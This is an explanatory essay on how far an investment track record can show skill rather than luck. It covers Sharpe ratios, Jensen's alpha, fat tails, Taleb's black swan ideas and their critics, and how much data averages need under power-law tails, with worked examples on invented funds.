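# Black Swans, Fat Tails and Luck: How Far an Investment Record Can Show Skill

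## What an investment record measures

An investment track record is the series of past returns people use to judge a fund manager or a trading strategy. Savers, pension funds and university endowments rely on track records to decide who should manage their money. The returns come partly from the manager's ability and partly from chance, and since the 1960s financial economists have developed measures and tests to separate the two.

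Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American essayist and former options trader, brought the problem to a wide public. (An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at an agreed price.) Taleb worked for several large banks, ran a hedge fund and later taught risk engineering at New York University. His first book for general readers, *Fooled by Randomness*, came out in 2001, and *The Black Swan* followed in 2007. A black swan, in Taleb's sense, is an event that the observer did not expect, that has a very large effect, and that people later explain as if they could have seen it coming.

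### Return, risk and benchmark

A return is the gain or loss on an investment over some period, including dividends, as a percentage of its starting value. The table gives five years of returns for an invented fund and for an index of the whole stock market. Over the same years, the risk-free rate, which is the return on a safe government bill, was 2% a year.

| Year | Fund | Market index | Benchmark (index bought partly with borrowed money) | Fund minus benchmark, in points |
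|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 18% | 26% | +6 |
| 2 | −19% | −12% | −19% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | 11% | −1 |
| 4 | 39% | 28% | 41% | −2 |
| 5 | −2% | −2% | −4% | +2 |
| Average | 12% | 8% | 11% | +1 |
| Standard deviation | 23.9 | 15.8 | 23.7 | 3.2 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 | |

The fund returned an average of 12% a year and the index 8%. These simple averages slightly overstate how fast both grew, because it takes a 25% gain to recover from a 20% loss. Over the five years, $100 in the fund grew to about $160, which is a compound return of 9.9% a year.

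The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average. The fund's five returns differ from their 12% average by 20, −31, −2, 27 and −14 points. The squares of these differences add up to 2,290. Dividing by four (one less than the number of years) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 23.9 points, against 15.8 for the index, so the fund returned more than the index but its returns also varied more.

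The Sharpe ratio combines the two facts into one number. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation, which gives (12 − 2) / 23.9 = 0.42 for the fund and (8 − 2) / 15.8 = 0.38 for the index. With only five years of data, both figures have a wide margin of error. According to Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, the economist William Sharpe introduced the measure in 1966 as a forecasting tool based on expected returns, and users later began using historical ones. Sharpe notes in *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement*, a set of lecture slides, that doubling the size of a position doubles both the average gain and the standard deviation, so an investor can't improve the ratio just by betting more.

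The fund took more risk than the index, which explains part of its lead of four points a year. When the index's return was one point above or below its average, the fund's return was about 1.5 points above or below its own average, on the best straight-line fit. Economists call the slope of that line beta. An investor can get a beta of 1.5 without a manager by putting up $100, borrowing another $50 at 2% and buying $150 of the index. That position would have returned 1.5 × 8% less 0.5 × 2%, or 11% a year. This is the fund's benchmark, the return an investor could have had at the same risk without the manager.

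Alpha is the average return above the benchmark, here one point a year. The other three points of the fund's lead were pay for taking more market risk. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, introduced the measure as the intercept of a regression:

fund return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return − risk-free rate)

With the averages from the table, 12 − 2 = 1 + 1.5 × (8 − 2).

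A careless choice of benchmark can still make market risk look like skill. Many investors use the information ratio, a relative of the Sharpe ratio that divides a manager's average lead over a chosen index by the standard deviation of that lead. The invented fund led the plain index by 14, −7, 2, 11 and 0 points, so its information ratio was 0.47. Kidd cites a well-known grading scheme in which 0.50 counts as "good". The fund nearly earns that grade, though an investor could have matched most of its lead by borrowing to buy an index fund.

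Arithmetic alone does not determine the right benchmark either. In *Luck versus Skill*, Cochrane and Moskowitz ask whether a manager delivers something that an investor cannot get from mechanical trading rules at low cost. On that view, a manager who only buys shares that are cheap relative to the firms' accounts has no alpha, because a low-cost fund can follow the same rule. But they also recognize that for an investor who has never heard of the rule, the extra return is as good as alpha. Alpha is therefore always relative to some alternative, and changing the alternative can change whether a record shows skill.

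### Skill and luck

In this literature, skill means a positive *true* alpha: the manager can expect to beat the benchmark, even if that doesn't happen in a given year. Luck is the manager's actual return minus the expected return. The record gives only an *estimated* alpha, which is the sum of the true alpha and the average luck. The invented fund's one point a year would fit equally well with a true alpha of three points and two points of bad luck, or a true alpha of minus one point and two points of good luck.

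Jensen described the intercept as the part of the return "due solely to the manager's ability", but warned that a positive value in any sample might be "mere random chance". The remedy was to divide alpha by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The result is the t-statistic, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for taking an alpha seriously (higher when the record is very short). The invented fund's alpha has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its t-statistic is about 0.6. The last column of the table also shows how weak the evidence is. Year 1 supplied more than all of the alpha, and the fund slightly trailed its benchmark over the other four years.

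Luck can put a skilled manager behind the benchmark and an unskilled one ahead of it, even over five years. If a skilled manager has a true alpha of two points a year, and chance spreads each year's result around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight points, the manager falls behind the benchmark in 40% of single years and is still behind after five years 29% of the time. An unskilled manager with the same spread, whose fees bring the true alpha down to minus one, is ahead after five years 39% of the time. The example involves no crash or fraud, only ordinary variation that is large compared with the skill.

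Real funds look much like this. Jensen estimated alphas for 115 American mutual funds, using between ten and twenty years of data on each. After expenses, the average alpha was −1.1% a year, and 76 of the 115 were negative. Adding back management expenses raised the average to −0.4%, so the typical manager's research did not earn enough to cover brokerage commissions. The size of an alpha is a poor guide unless one also knows how noisy the returns around it were. A utilities fund had the highest alpha in the sample, 5.8% a year over 14 years, but its t-statistic was only 2.03. Corporate Leaders Trust had an alpha only a third as large but almost the same t-statistic, 1.89, because it had a 20-year record and its returns strayed much less from its benchmark.

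### The shape of a distribution

A distribution is the set of all possible outcomes and their probabilities. The returns in a record are a few draws from it. The distribution's mean, or expected return, is the average outcome weighted by probability, and its standard deviation measures the spread. These two numbers fully determine a bell curve. Investment returns often have distributions with other shapes, for which two further measures matter.

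Skewness measures lopsidedness. It is the average of the cubes of each outcome's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Cubing keeps the sign, so a few very large losses make the average negative. Consider a strategy that beats its benchmark by one point in nineteen years out of twenty, on average, and trails it by 19 points in the remaining year. The gains and losses cancel, so the true alpha is zero, but the skewness is about −4, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution. Traders call this pattern of frequent small gains and rare large losses negative skew. Positive skew means frequent small losses and an occasional large win. Kidd warns that the Sharpe ratio suits only investments with roughly bell-shaped returns, because it penalises large gains and large losses alike and does not measure lopsidedness.

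Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the cube, and measures how much extreme observations contribute to the spread. An outcome half a standard deviation from the mean adds one-sixteenth to the sum being averaged, while one five standard deviations away adds 625, so the result depends mostly on the extremes. The bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the nineteen-in-twenty strategy has one of about 18. Textbooks long described kurtosis as the "peakedness" of a curve, but Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P.*, argues that it describes the tails and reveals almost nothing about the peak.

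Kurtosis is hard to estimate from an investment record. In *Severe problems with kurtosis*, Vidmar and Vratanar (2025) drew 1,000 samples of 100 observations each from a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, and computed the standard 95% confidence interval for kurtosis from each sample. None of the intervals contained the true value. Vidmar and Vratanar agree with an earlier conclusion that estimating kurtosis takes thousands of observations, while ten years of monthly returns provide only 120.

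*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a technical book (Taleb, 2020), compares human height with personal wealth to show how much the tails of a distribution can matter. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, an even split is improbable, and the most likely case is that one has about $35,999,000 and the other $1,000. Height is thin-tailed, so an extreme total comes from several moderately unusual contributions. Wealth is fat-tailed, which means that extreme values are far more frequent than under the bell curve and a single one can dominate the total.

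Under a bell curve, two separate deviations of three standard deviations have a joint probability of about 1.8 in a million, while a single deviation of six standard deviations has a probability of about one in a billion. The pair is therefore about 1,800 times more likely. In a fat-tailed domain, by contrast, ruin is more likely to come from one extreme event than from a run of bad ones.

Fat tails also make most periods calmer. A bell curve puts 68% of outcomes within one standard deviation of the mean. For tails like those of financial markets, Taleb puts the share at between 75% and 95%. A fat-tailed investment can therefore look safer than a thin-tailed one with the same standard deviation if its track record doesn't yet include an extreme outcome.

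### Two ways to misread a good record

Investors mistake luck for skill in two quite different ways, and the same word, "luck", tends to cover both.

A selection error occurs when someone picks a good record out of many and judges it as if it had been the only one. The mathematics magazine *Plus* gives a simple example in a 2002 review of *Fooled by Randomness*. If traders with no skill have a good year half the time, one in 32 will have five good years running, and the public will see the advertisement for that trader's fund. Among the 115 real funds that Jensen studied, three had alphas that were significantly positive at the 5% level, a threshold that a fund with no skill passes one time in twenty. If all 115 had true alphas of zero, five or six would be expected to pass by chance. An investor who saw only the three successful records could not have known that this was fewer than chance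 alone would be expected to produce.

A short-record error can occur even with a single record, when it is too short to contain the rare event on which the result depends. The nineteen-in-twenty strategy has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a bad year. Its record then shows ten identical gains, and any measure that divides by the standard deviation becomes infinite, even though the true alpha is zero. Jorion (2001), in a review of *Fooled by Randomness* for the magazine *Risk*, highlights the book's examples of traders who "blew up", meaning they lost more than they had ever thought possible, after a string of profitable years.

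Selection errors and short-record errors have different causes and need different corrections. Selection errors occur even with fair coins, where tails are as thin as they can be, and they grow with the number of candidates. Someone who knows how many traders started can correct for them. Knowing that number does not help with a short-record error, because the missing information concerns an event that has not happened yet. That information has to come from outside the returns, for instance from examining what the manager owns and owes.

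The two errors can also combine. Suppose a thousand managers all run the nineteen-in-twenty strategy for ten years. If their bad years are independent, about 600 of them will have perfect records, and anyone who looks for the other 400 or so can see the risk. But if a single market event causes all the losses at once, there is a 60% chance that all thousand managers will have perfect records, in which case comparing them will not reveal the risk.

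## What Taleb means by a black swan

An event that would hit all thousand managers at once, but appears in none of their records, is close to what Taleb calls a black swan. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he defines the term by three attributes: the event is a surprise, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility"; it has an extreme impact; and people explain it in hindsight. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can be good or bad. In a footnote he adds that it can also be something everyone expected that doesn't happen.

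The name comes from a standard example in logic. Europeans had seen only white swans until they reached Australia, where a single black one refuted the rule that all swans are white, which millions of sightings had seemed to confirm. Taleb is interested in exceptions that have large consequences. He argues that because nobody can predict them, people should arrange their affairs to avoid being ruined by the bad ones and to be able to benefit from the good ones.

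### The turkey and the butcher

In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), an essay for the website Edge, Taleb illustrates the idea with a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days. Every meal adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. The butcher comes on day 1,001, just when that evidence is strongest.

The turkey cannot judge its danger from how long it has been fed, because the farmer is fattening it for a particular date, and more days of feeding would not reveal that date. Even if the chance of slaughter were the same every day, 1,000 days without it would rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a daily chance above about 0.3%, or once in 334 days. That limit still allows a large risk over the following year.

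The butcher knows what will happen on day 1,001, and for him it is routine, so whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb notes in the prologue that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and he considers the search for an "objective Black Swan" the worst misreading of his book.

Likewise, the bad year in the nineteen-in-twenty strategy will be a black swan to an investor who has seen only ten good annual returns, but not to one in the same fund who has read its contracts and worked out what a crash would cost. Taleb writes in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), a more technical version of the Edge essay, that the banking crisis that began in 2007 was not a black swan to anyone who had looked closely at how banks measured risk.

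### Mediocristan and Extremistan

How much an unseen event can matter depends on the quantity in question. Taleb uses the name Mediocristan for the domain of thin-tailed quantities, such as human height, and Extremistan for the domain of fat-tailed ones, such as personal wealth. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people hardly changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates increases their total wealth many times over.

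In Mediocristan, extreme cases resemble each other. A woman of 79 in a rich country can expect to live about ten more years and a woman of 90 another 4.7, so someone who hears that a woman is "over 90" knows roughly how old she is. But an investor who correctly foresees a "large" market move still knows little about its size. Taleb pooled price data on 43 economic variables, including currencies, share indices and commodities, and measured each move in mean deviations (the average absolute size of a move). Upward moves larger than three mean deviations averaged 4.2, and those larger than ten averaged 13.9. Under a bell curve, moves larger than ten would have averaged about 10.2.

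A single day can also account for nearly all the variation in a long record. Taleb gives the example of a portfolio exposed to British interest rates between 1988 and 2008. Close to 99% of its variation came on the day the European Monetary System, which tied European currencies together, collapsed. A manager who took over the portfolio the next morning would have had a record with very little variation.

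Taleb also assigns to Extremistan any domain whose probabilities he doesn't know. This is a sensible precaution, but it means he sometimes applies the label without evidence of fat tails.

### One past, many distributions

Investors see only returns and have to infer the distribution that produced them. Taleb calls this the inverse problem. Many distributions fit the same past returns equally well, or nearly so, but imply different chances of events that have not happened yet. The table compares the nineteen-in-twenty strategy (B) with two other invented strategies. All three beat their benchmark by one point in a good year.

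| Strategy | Chance of a bad year | Points lost to the benchmark in a bad year | True alpha, points a year | Chance of ten good years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | +1 | 100% |
| B | 1 in 20 | 19 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 in 50 | 100 | −1 | 82% |

All three strategies could produce ten good years in a row. Such a record is only 1.2 times as probable under A as under C, so it is almost useless for telling the best strategy from the worst. C is also more likely than B to produce it, although C is the worse investment.

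More data would help, but Taleb shows that estimating the frequency of a rare event takes a lot of it, even if the future resembles the past. For an event that happens once in 1,000 days, one needs more than 1,000 days of data, say 3,000. For one that happens once in 5,000 days, one needs 15,000 or more, which is at least 60 years at 250 trading days a year.

Even 60 years would give only a rough answer, because the expected number of events in that time is three. If they occur independently, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, a 15% chance of seeing exactly one and an 8% chance of seeing six or more. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 100 events, or 2,000 years of trading. A ten-year record has a 61% chance of containing no such event.

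These errors matter because the size of the loss multiplies them. If the event wipes out half of a fund and happens once in 20 years, it costs an average of 2.5 percentage points a year. An analyst who happened to see one event in 60 years would estimate the cost at 0.8 points, and one who saw six would estimate it at 5. These estimates differ by several times the average shortfall of 1.1 points a year that Jensen found among mutual funds.

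People rely on theory when they lack data on rare events. Taleb mentions a financial economist who told *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2007 that markets had just seen events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Nobody has 10,000 years of market data, so the figure must have come from a model. The rarer the event, the more its estimated probability depends on the model rather than on observations.

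### Being right often and still losing money

Taleb uses two distinctions to map where statistics can be trusted. The first is between thin and fat tails, and the second is between payoffs that depend only on whether an event happens and those that also depend on its size.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no payoff** | A bet on a coin toss. Statistics works very well. | A fixed-sum bet that shares will fall by 10% this year. Errors do little harm, because the payoff is the same however far shares fall. |
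| **Payoff depends on size** | The total weight of the passengers in a lift. Statistics usually works. | A share portfolio, especially one bought with borrowed money. Relying on statistical models is dangerous. |

The bottom right corner is the "fourth quadrant" of Taleb's titles. He advises getting out of it by changing the payoff, since nobody can change the tails of the market. Someone who keeps 90% of their savings in government bills and 10% in risky shares can't lose much more than 10%, however badly they have misjudged the chance of a crash. Probabilities still matter, because holding so many bills means giving up most of the return on shares, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely and how severe a crash would be.

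*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) applies the distinction to forecasting. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist known for forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on yes-or-no questions. He and Taleb agree that such "binaries" are largely immune to black swans, but that most real exposures are "vanilla", meaning that their payoffs vary. They also agree that using binary bets to protect a vanilla exposure "can be disastrous". Suppose an investor with $1 million in shares buys a bet that pays $100,000 if the market falls by more than 10%. The bet roughly covers the loss from an 11% fall. If the market halves, the forecast is right and the bet pays out, but the investor still loses $400,000.

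According to Taleb, the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis but not how deep it would be, and later needed a rescue.

A success rate leaves out how much a trader wins or loses each time. A trader who makes $1 on 99 trades out of 100 and loses $150 on the other is right 99% of the time but loses an average of 51 cents a trade. A trader who loses $1 nine times out of ten and makes $15 the tenth time is usually wrong but makes an average of 60 cents. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb complains that researchers in economics and decision science "way too often" use one of these measures, success rate or payoff, as a proxy for the other. Investors do the same when they judge a fund by its percentage of profitable months.

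### From a good outcome to a story of skill

The third attribute of a black swan is that people explain it in hindsight. In *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, Taleb (2004) argues that people remember the past as a compressed narrative, which makes events look less random than they were. He calls this distortion hindsight bias. His later work uses "narrative fallacy" for the habit of fitting a convincing story to past events.

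An investor can make this mistake when a fund has beaten its benchmark for five years and the manager explains why, describing a research process and a few decisions that turned out well. Every detail may be true, but a lucky manager could give much the same account. If 90% of skilled managers with good records can explain their success convincingly, and so can 85% of the lucky ones, then hearing a convincing explanation raises the odds of skill by only 6%. Reasons that the manager wrote down before each trade would be better evidence, because nobody could have fitted them to the outcome.

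Professional economists are prone to it too. In 2004 Ben Bernanke, who later became chairman of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of a "great moderation" in which economic life was becoming more stable. Taleb compares this to the turkey's reasoning. The calm was real, but it was a mistake to treat it, and economists' explanations for it, as evidence that a large shock had become less likely. A friend of Taleb's borrowed money to buy a package of subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with poor credit) because the seller said that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe".

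The fallacy can also count against a manager. After a large loss, people find reasons why it was bound to happen, and a manager who took a good bet and lost will look reckless.

In the prologue, Taleb says free markets succeed because they "allow people to be lucky" through trial and error, not because they reward skill. The narrative fallacy gives a reason to discount the story that comes with a record, but it doesn't establish this claim, and it leaves open whether the manager has skill. Taleb also admits that his book is inconsistent, as the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit pointed out to him, because it attacks people's weakness for stories mainly by telling stories.

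### What the statisticians objected to

In August 2007 *The American Statistician*, a professional journal, ran a group of articles on *The Black Swan*, partly because of the book's insults. *The Black Swan* (2008), a post on a statistics blog, repeats some of the lines the journal had quoted, including that statisticians are "computing people, not thinkers". The articles were more generous than one might expect, judging by the extracts in *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* on MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics.

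The journal's editors, Westfall and Hilbe, recommended the book for its ideas. But they accused Taleb of an error like the turkey's, because he had met a few statisticians who ignored outliers and concluded from this small, biased sample that all of them did. Brown, a friend of Taleb's, thought him "maybe 20 percent wrong". He also believed that the book contained little that was new to statisticians and that Taleb did not know whole subfields of statistics.

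Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its mean, but he objected to an example from the book in which the largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling. One of them followed the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter. Lund asked what the model was supposed to describe and what the data represented. A model of the gaming tables doesn't cover threats to the owner's family, so the kidnapping doesn't refute it. The casino still has to pay for both kinds of loss, and investors are in the same position. Monthly returns may describe a fund's ordinary market risk quite well but contain no information about fraud.

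The statistician Andrew Gelman made another reply in a review that Jain (2007) quotes in *The Black Swan*. He pointed out that multilevel models, which combine components on several scales, can produce "various black swan behavior" even when each component is a bell curve. So statisticians do have models that generate extremes, but the inverse problem remains because choosing among these models and setting their parameters still requires data on rare events.

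Taleb answered in the same issue that the book criticises statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praised the success of statistics in measurement, gambling theory and physics, and in applications where errors do little damage. As the blog post quotes him, he objected to unrigorous estimates of small probabilities, the false comfort people take from them, and the use of measures like the Sharpe ratio where tails are fat. The blogger replied that no good applied statistician would make these mistakes. By 2008 Taleb was saying that he had never disagreed with statisticians, "only with users of statistical methods".

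This claim is much smaller than the one in the prologue, which calls the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud" and accuses almost all social scientists of believing that their tools could measure uncertainty. It is also easier to defend, and the financial crisis made it more persuasive. Looking back in *Taleb + 3.5 years*, Gelman wrote that Taleb "really was right about a lot of things" and that the experts Taleb had attacked "were not always reasonable at all".

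### Known but rare risks

An event can be rare without being a black swan. Few homeowners ever have a serious fire, but insurers can price the risk because they have data on millions of houses. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* describes a World Bank framework that separates known unknowns, which have a known distribution, from unknown unknowns, for which nobody can tell what the distribution looks like or whether there is one. Under this framework, only unknown unknowns count as black swans, and they are uninsurable.

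Under the World Bank's definition, unpredictability is a property of the event, whereas Taleb says it depends on the observer. People often use the term without specifying which they mean, so they disagree about cases. For example, some researchers called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan, but Taleb called it a white swan because a global pandemic was certain to happen eventually.

Everyone knows that market crashes happen, but nobody knows how often or how bad the next one will be. Taleb uses the term "grey swan" for rare events that a model can at least allow for. Replacing a bell curve with a fat-tailed distribution turns some black swans into grey swans, because a crash then has a probability large enough to take into account, though that probability depends heavily on the tail exponent. A manager who loses money in a crash can therefore rarely claim that the event was unimaginable,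 and it is more useful to ask whether the manager had prepared for a loss of that size.

### Can the thesis be refuted?

Taleb writes in the prologue that "just about everything of significance around you might qualify" as a black swan, and that a small number of black swans explain almost everything in the world. It is hard to imagine evidence against this, because any important event will have surprised somebody, and one that surprised nobody would not count as a black swan. Taleb says that he does not rely on selected examples, a practice he calls naïve empiricism, but in the prologue he supports his claim about history mostly by giving examples and inviting readers to recall the surprises in their own lives.

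The idea can be tested once someone specifies whose expectations count and writes them down in advance. Suppose a bank's risk model gives a daily loss that the bank should exceed on 1% of days. Over 1,000 days, the bank should have about ten breaches, and 25 would be strong evidence against the model. Like other binary measures, though, this test counts breaches and ignores their size.

Some of Taleb's statistical claims can be tested as stated. For his 43 economic variables, Taleb added up the moves beyond 7% in each year and compared the total with the following year's. Large moves in one year did not predict large moves in the next, although the average size of moves did predict the next year's average. A reliable warning sign of large moves would show that they are more predictable than he believes.

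Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, argues in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) that such signs exist. A dragon king is an event too large even for the fat-tailed distribution that fits the other events, because a different mechanism produced it. In a market bubble, for instance, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further until the process breaks down. A system close to breaking down may recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more widely, which would give an observer some warning.

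If Sornette is right, a manager could have the skill to avoid some crashes, and losses in them are not just bad luck. But an event can be an outlier in the data without any precursors. Researchers who looked for dragon kings among market falls found the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Feedback between traders is a plausible cause of that crash. The researchers also found falls that coincided with terrorist attacks, including the London bombings of 2005, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted those falls from earlier prices.

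## How fat tails weaken what averages can tell

The average of a track record estimates the manager's expected return. Averaging works because good and bad luck tend to cancel over many periods, but they cancel more slowly when a few extreme returns make up much of the total. The size of this slowdown depends on how fat the tails are, which researchers can measure at least roughly for stock markets.

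### Evidence from market prices

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled price changes as independent draws from a bell curve. Benoit Mandelbrot (1963), in *The variation of certain speculative prices*, tested this idea on cotton. He used daily New York prices from 1900 to 1905, a daily price index from 1944 to 1958, and monthly prices from 1880 to 1940. In all three sets, large changes were far more common than a bell curve allows, and a single distribution fitted them all fairly well once he adjusted for scale. Its tails follow a power law:

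chance of a change larger than x = C × x^(−α)

Here C is a constant and α is the tail exponent, which is unrelated to a manager's alpha. Mandelbrot put α at 1.7. His distribution belongs to the stable laws, a family in which the sum of many independent draws has the same shape as a single draw. The bell curve is the thin-tailed member of the family, and all the others have an α below 2.

Researchers with far more data later found thinner tails in share prices. Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, analysed every trade on three US stock markets in 1994 and 1995, and estimated α at 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. Under an inverse cubic law, α is 3, so doubling the size of a move cuts its probability to an eighth. Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues, in *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices*,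 also found values near 3 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies and for the main indices of Tokyo and Hong Kong.

Recent estimates scatter around the same value. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) reports exponents between 2.41 and 3.99 for daily returns on various stock indices, with a mean of 3.15. For the S&P 500, *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives 2.52, while *Time-Varying Tails* (Li and Peng, 2026) gives about 3.3 for daily losses between 1990 and June 2026, and 2.4 to 4.6 for shorter stretches of that period. The review *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) concludes that an exponent of 3 is not universal enough to count as a law.

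Even so, any value in this range is far from the bell curve. The table compares a bell curve with a Student t distribution of the same standard deviation, which is also bell-shaped in the middle but has power-law tails, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| Size of the daily fall | Bell curve | Student t with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 standard deviations | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 2.5 years |
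| More than 10 standard deviations | Once in 5 × 10^20 years | Once in 19 years |

The largest daily fall in the S&P 500 since 1990, in March 2020, was about 12%, or roughly ten times the index's daily standard deviation. Under the Student t distribution, the expected number of such falls over that period is about two.

### Which moments exist

The mean, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the kurtosis depend on the averages of the first, second and fourth powers of returns, respectively. Mathematicians call these averages moments. Under a power law, some of them are infinite.

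To see why, take an α of 3 and compare moves of a certain size with moves twice as large. The larger moves are an eighth as common. Each adds twice as much to the mean, so together they add only a quarter as much as the smaller moves. They add half as much to the variance, because squaring makes each count four times as much. But in the fourth moment each counts 16 times as much, so together they add *twice* as much as the smaller moves, and moves twice as large again add twice as much as that. The total has no limit. In general, for a pure power law that starts at 1, known as a Pareto distribution,

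average of x^p = α / (α − p) if p is less than α, and infinite otherwise

| Tail exponent | Finite mean? | Finite variance? | Finite kurtosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α of 1 or below | No | No | No |
| Above 1, up to 2 (Mandelbrot's cotton) | Yes | No | No |
| Above 2, up to 4 (most estimates for share indices) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An infinite moment is easy to miss because any actual record gives a finite number. The warning sign is that this number never settles as the record grows. Mandelbrot plotted the average squared change in cotton prices as he added more days, and the average kept jumping.

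If Mandelbrot's α of 1.7 held for shares, a fund's returns would have no finite standard deviation, so its Sharpe ratio would be undefined. With an α of 3, both measures exist, but a fund's record gives poor estimates of them because the error in an estimated variance depends on the kurtosis, which is infinite at that α.

### How much data an average needs

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of how quickly averaging removes luck. Add up n independent returns, and let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of the sum, which is its average distance from its expected value. For a bell curve, M(n) grows with the square root of n, because gains and losses partly cancel. If one return made up nearly the whole sum, nothing would cancel it, and M(n) would grow almost in proportion to n. Taleb's κ (kappa) places a distribution between these extremes:

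M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2 − κ))

At κ = 0 the exponent is one half, as for the bell curve. At κ = 1 the exponent is one, so M(n) grows in proportion to n. The error of the average is M(n) divided by n, so in this case a longer record doesn't reduce the error.

Two draws are enough for a first estimate. For a Student t with α = 3, M(2) is 1.50 times M(1), compared with 1.41 times for a bell curve. Solving the equation gives κ = 2 − ln 2 / ln 1.50, or 0.29. Taleb then gives a rule for how many observations would match the accuracy of n_g draws from a bell curve:

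n = n_g^(1/(1 − κ))

It takes 30^(1/0.71), or about 120, draws from a Student t distribution with α = 3 to match 30 draws from a bell curve. A one-sided Pareto distribution with the same α, whose κ is about 0.46, requires 543 draws because it has no bell-shaped centre to dampen ordinary variation. The tail exponent alone therefore doesn't determine how much data an average requires.

Taleb calls the rule a "simple approximation", and it overstates the requirement. By the definition of κ, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)). Setting this equal to the bell curve's n_g^(−1/2) gives

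n = n_g^((2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ)))

which is about 60 for the Student t and 130 for the Pareto. Even these numbers are too high, because κ falls as the sum grows and comes to resemble a bell curve. With the values that Taleb lists for sums of 30 to 100 draws, the answers are about 45 and 62. For stable laws, κ is always 2 − α, so the formula is exact.

| Distribution | Taleb's rule | From the definition of κ |
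|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 30 | 30 |
| Student t, α = 3 | 120 | About 45 |
| One-sided Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | About 62 |
| Stable law, α = 1.5 | 900 | About 165 |
| Stable law, α = 1.25 | 810,000 | About 4,900 |

If monthly returns had tails like those of the Student t distribution, an investor would need 45 months of data instead of 30, a manageable increase. The requirement becomes very large only as α approaches 1, where some researchers place the returns on start-ups. Taleb's broader claim, that averages can be useless even when the mean exists, is right for that region. For ordinary share returns, his figure of 120 greatly overstates the problem.

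But κ measures only the typical error. It gives no special weight to the rare record in which one extreme return pulls the average far from the true mean.

### When one day outweighs decades

The British interest-rate portfolio that Taleb described is an extreme case of such a record, because nearly all its variation came from one day. To see how common the pattern is, he calculated how much of the fourth moment came from the largest daily move in each of his 43 economic variables. With 10,000 days of data from a bell curve, the largest day should supply about 0.6%. The median for his variables was 12%, and in seven of them a single day supplied more than half.

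The table shows four of them. The last column gives the same day's share of the squared returns, which determine the standard deviation. These shares follow from Taleb's figures if a year has 250 trading days.

| Variable | Years of data | Kurtosis | Largest day's share of fourth powers | Largest day's share of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term sterling interest rates | 17 | 852 | 75% | 39% |
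| Silver | 46 | 160 | 94% | 11% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 38 | 79% | 5% |
| Wheat | 49 | 5.6 | 2% | 0.3% |

The kurtosis of the S&P 500 thus comes mostly from one day, the crash of October 1987. Anyone who measured it a month before the crash would have got a far lower number. The standard deviation is much less sensitive to a single day, except in the case of sterling interest rates.

How much the crash lowers the average return depends on the length of the record. The S&P 500 fell by 20.5% that day. This loss lowers the average by about 0.4 percentage points a year over 56 years, but by more than two points a year over ten years, roughly twice the average shortfall that Jensen found among mutual funds. The average returns of two managers with identical methods could differ by that much only because one started a month after the crash.

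### Why a negatively skewed record usually flatters

A sample average is unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel out across all possible records. But an investor sees only one record, and if the strategy has negative skew, the average return in that record is more likely than not to be higher than the strategy's true average.

The nineteen-in-twenty strategy has a true alpha of zero, but its possible ten-year records look like this:

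| Bad years in ten | Probability | Average shown by the record, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | +1 |
| 1 | 32% | −1 |
| 2 | 7% | −3 |
| 3 or more | 1% | −5 or worse |

The probability-weighted mean of the averages is zero. But 60% of investors would see a record that overstates the true average, and the rest would see one that understates it, sometimes badly. With positive skew, the pattern reverses. Taleb's example is a biotech company, whose past results probably understate its expected earnings because the big discovery hasn't come yet.

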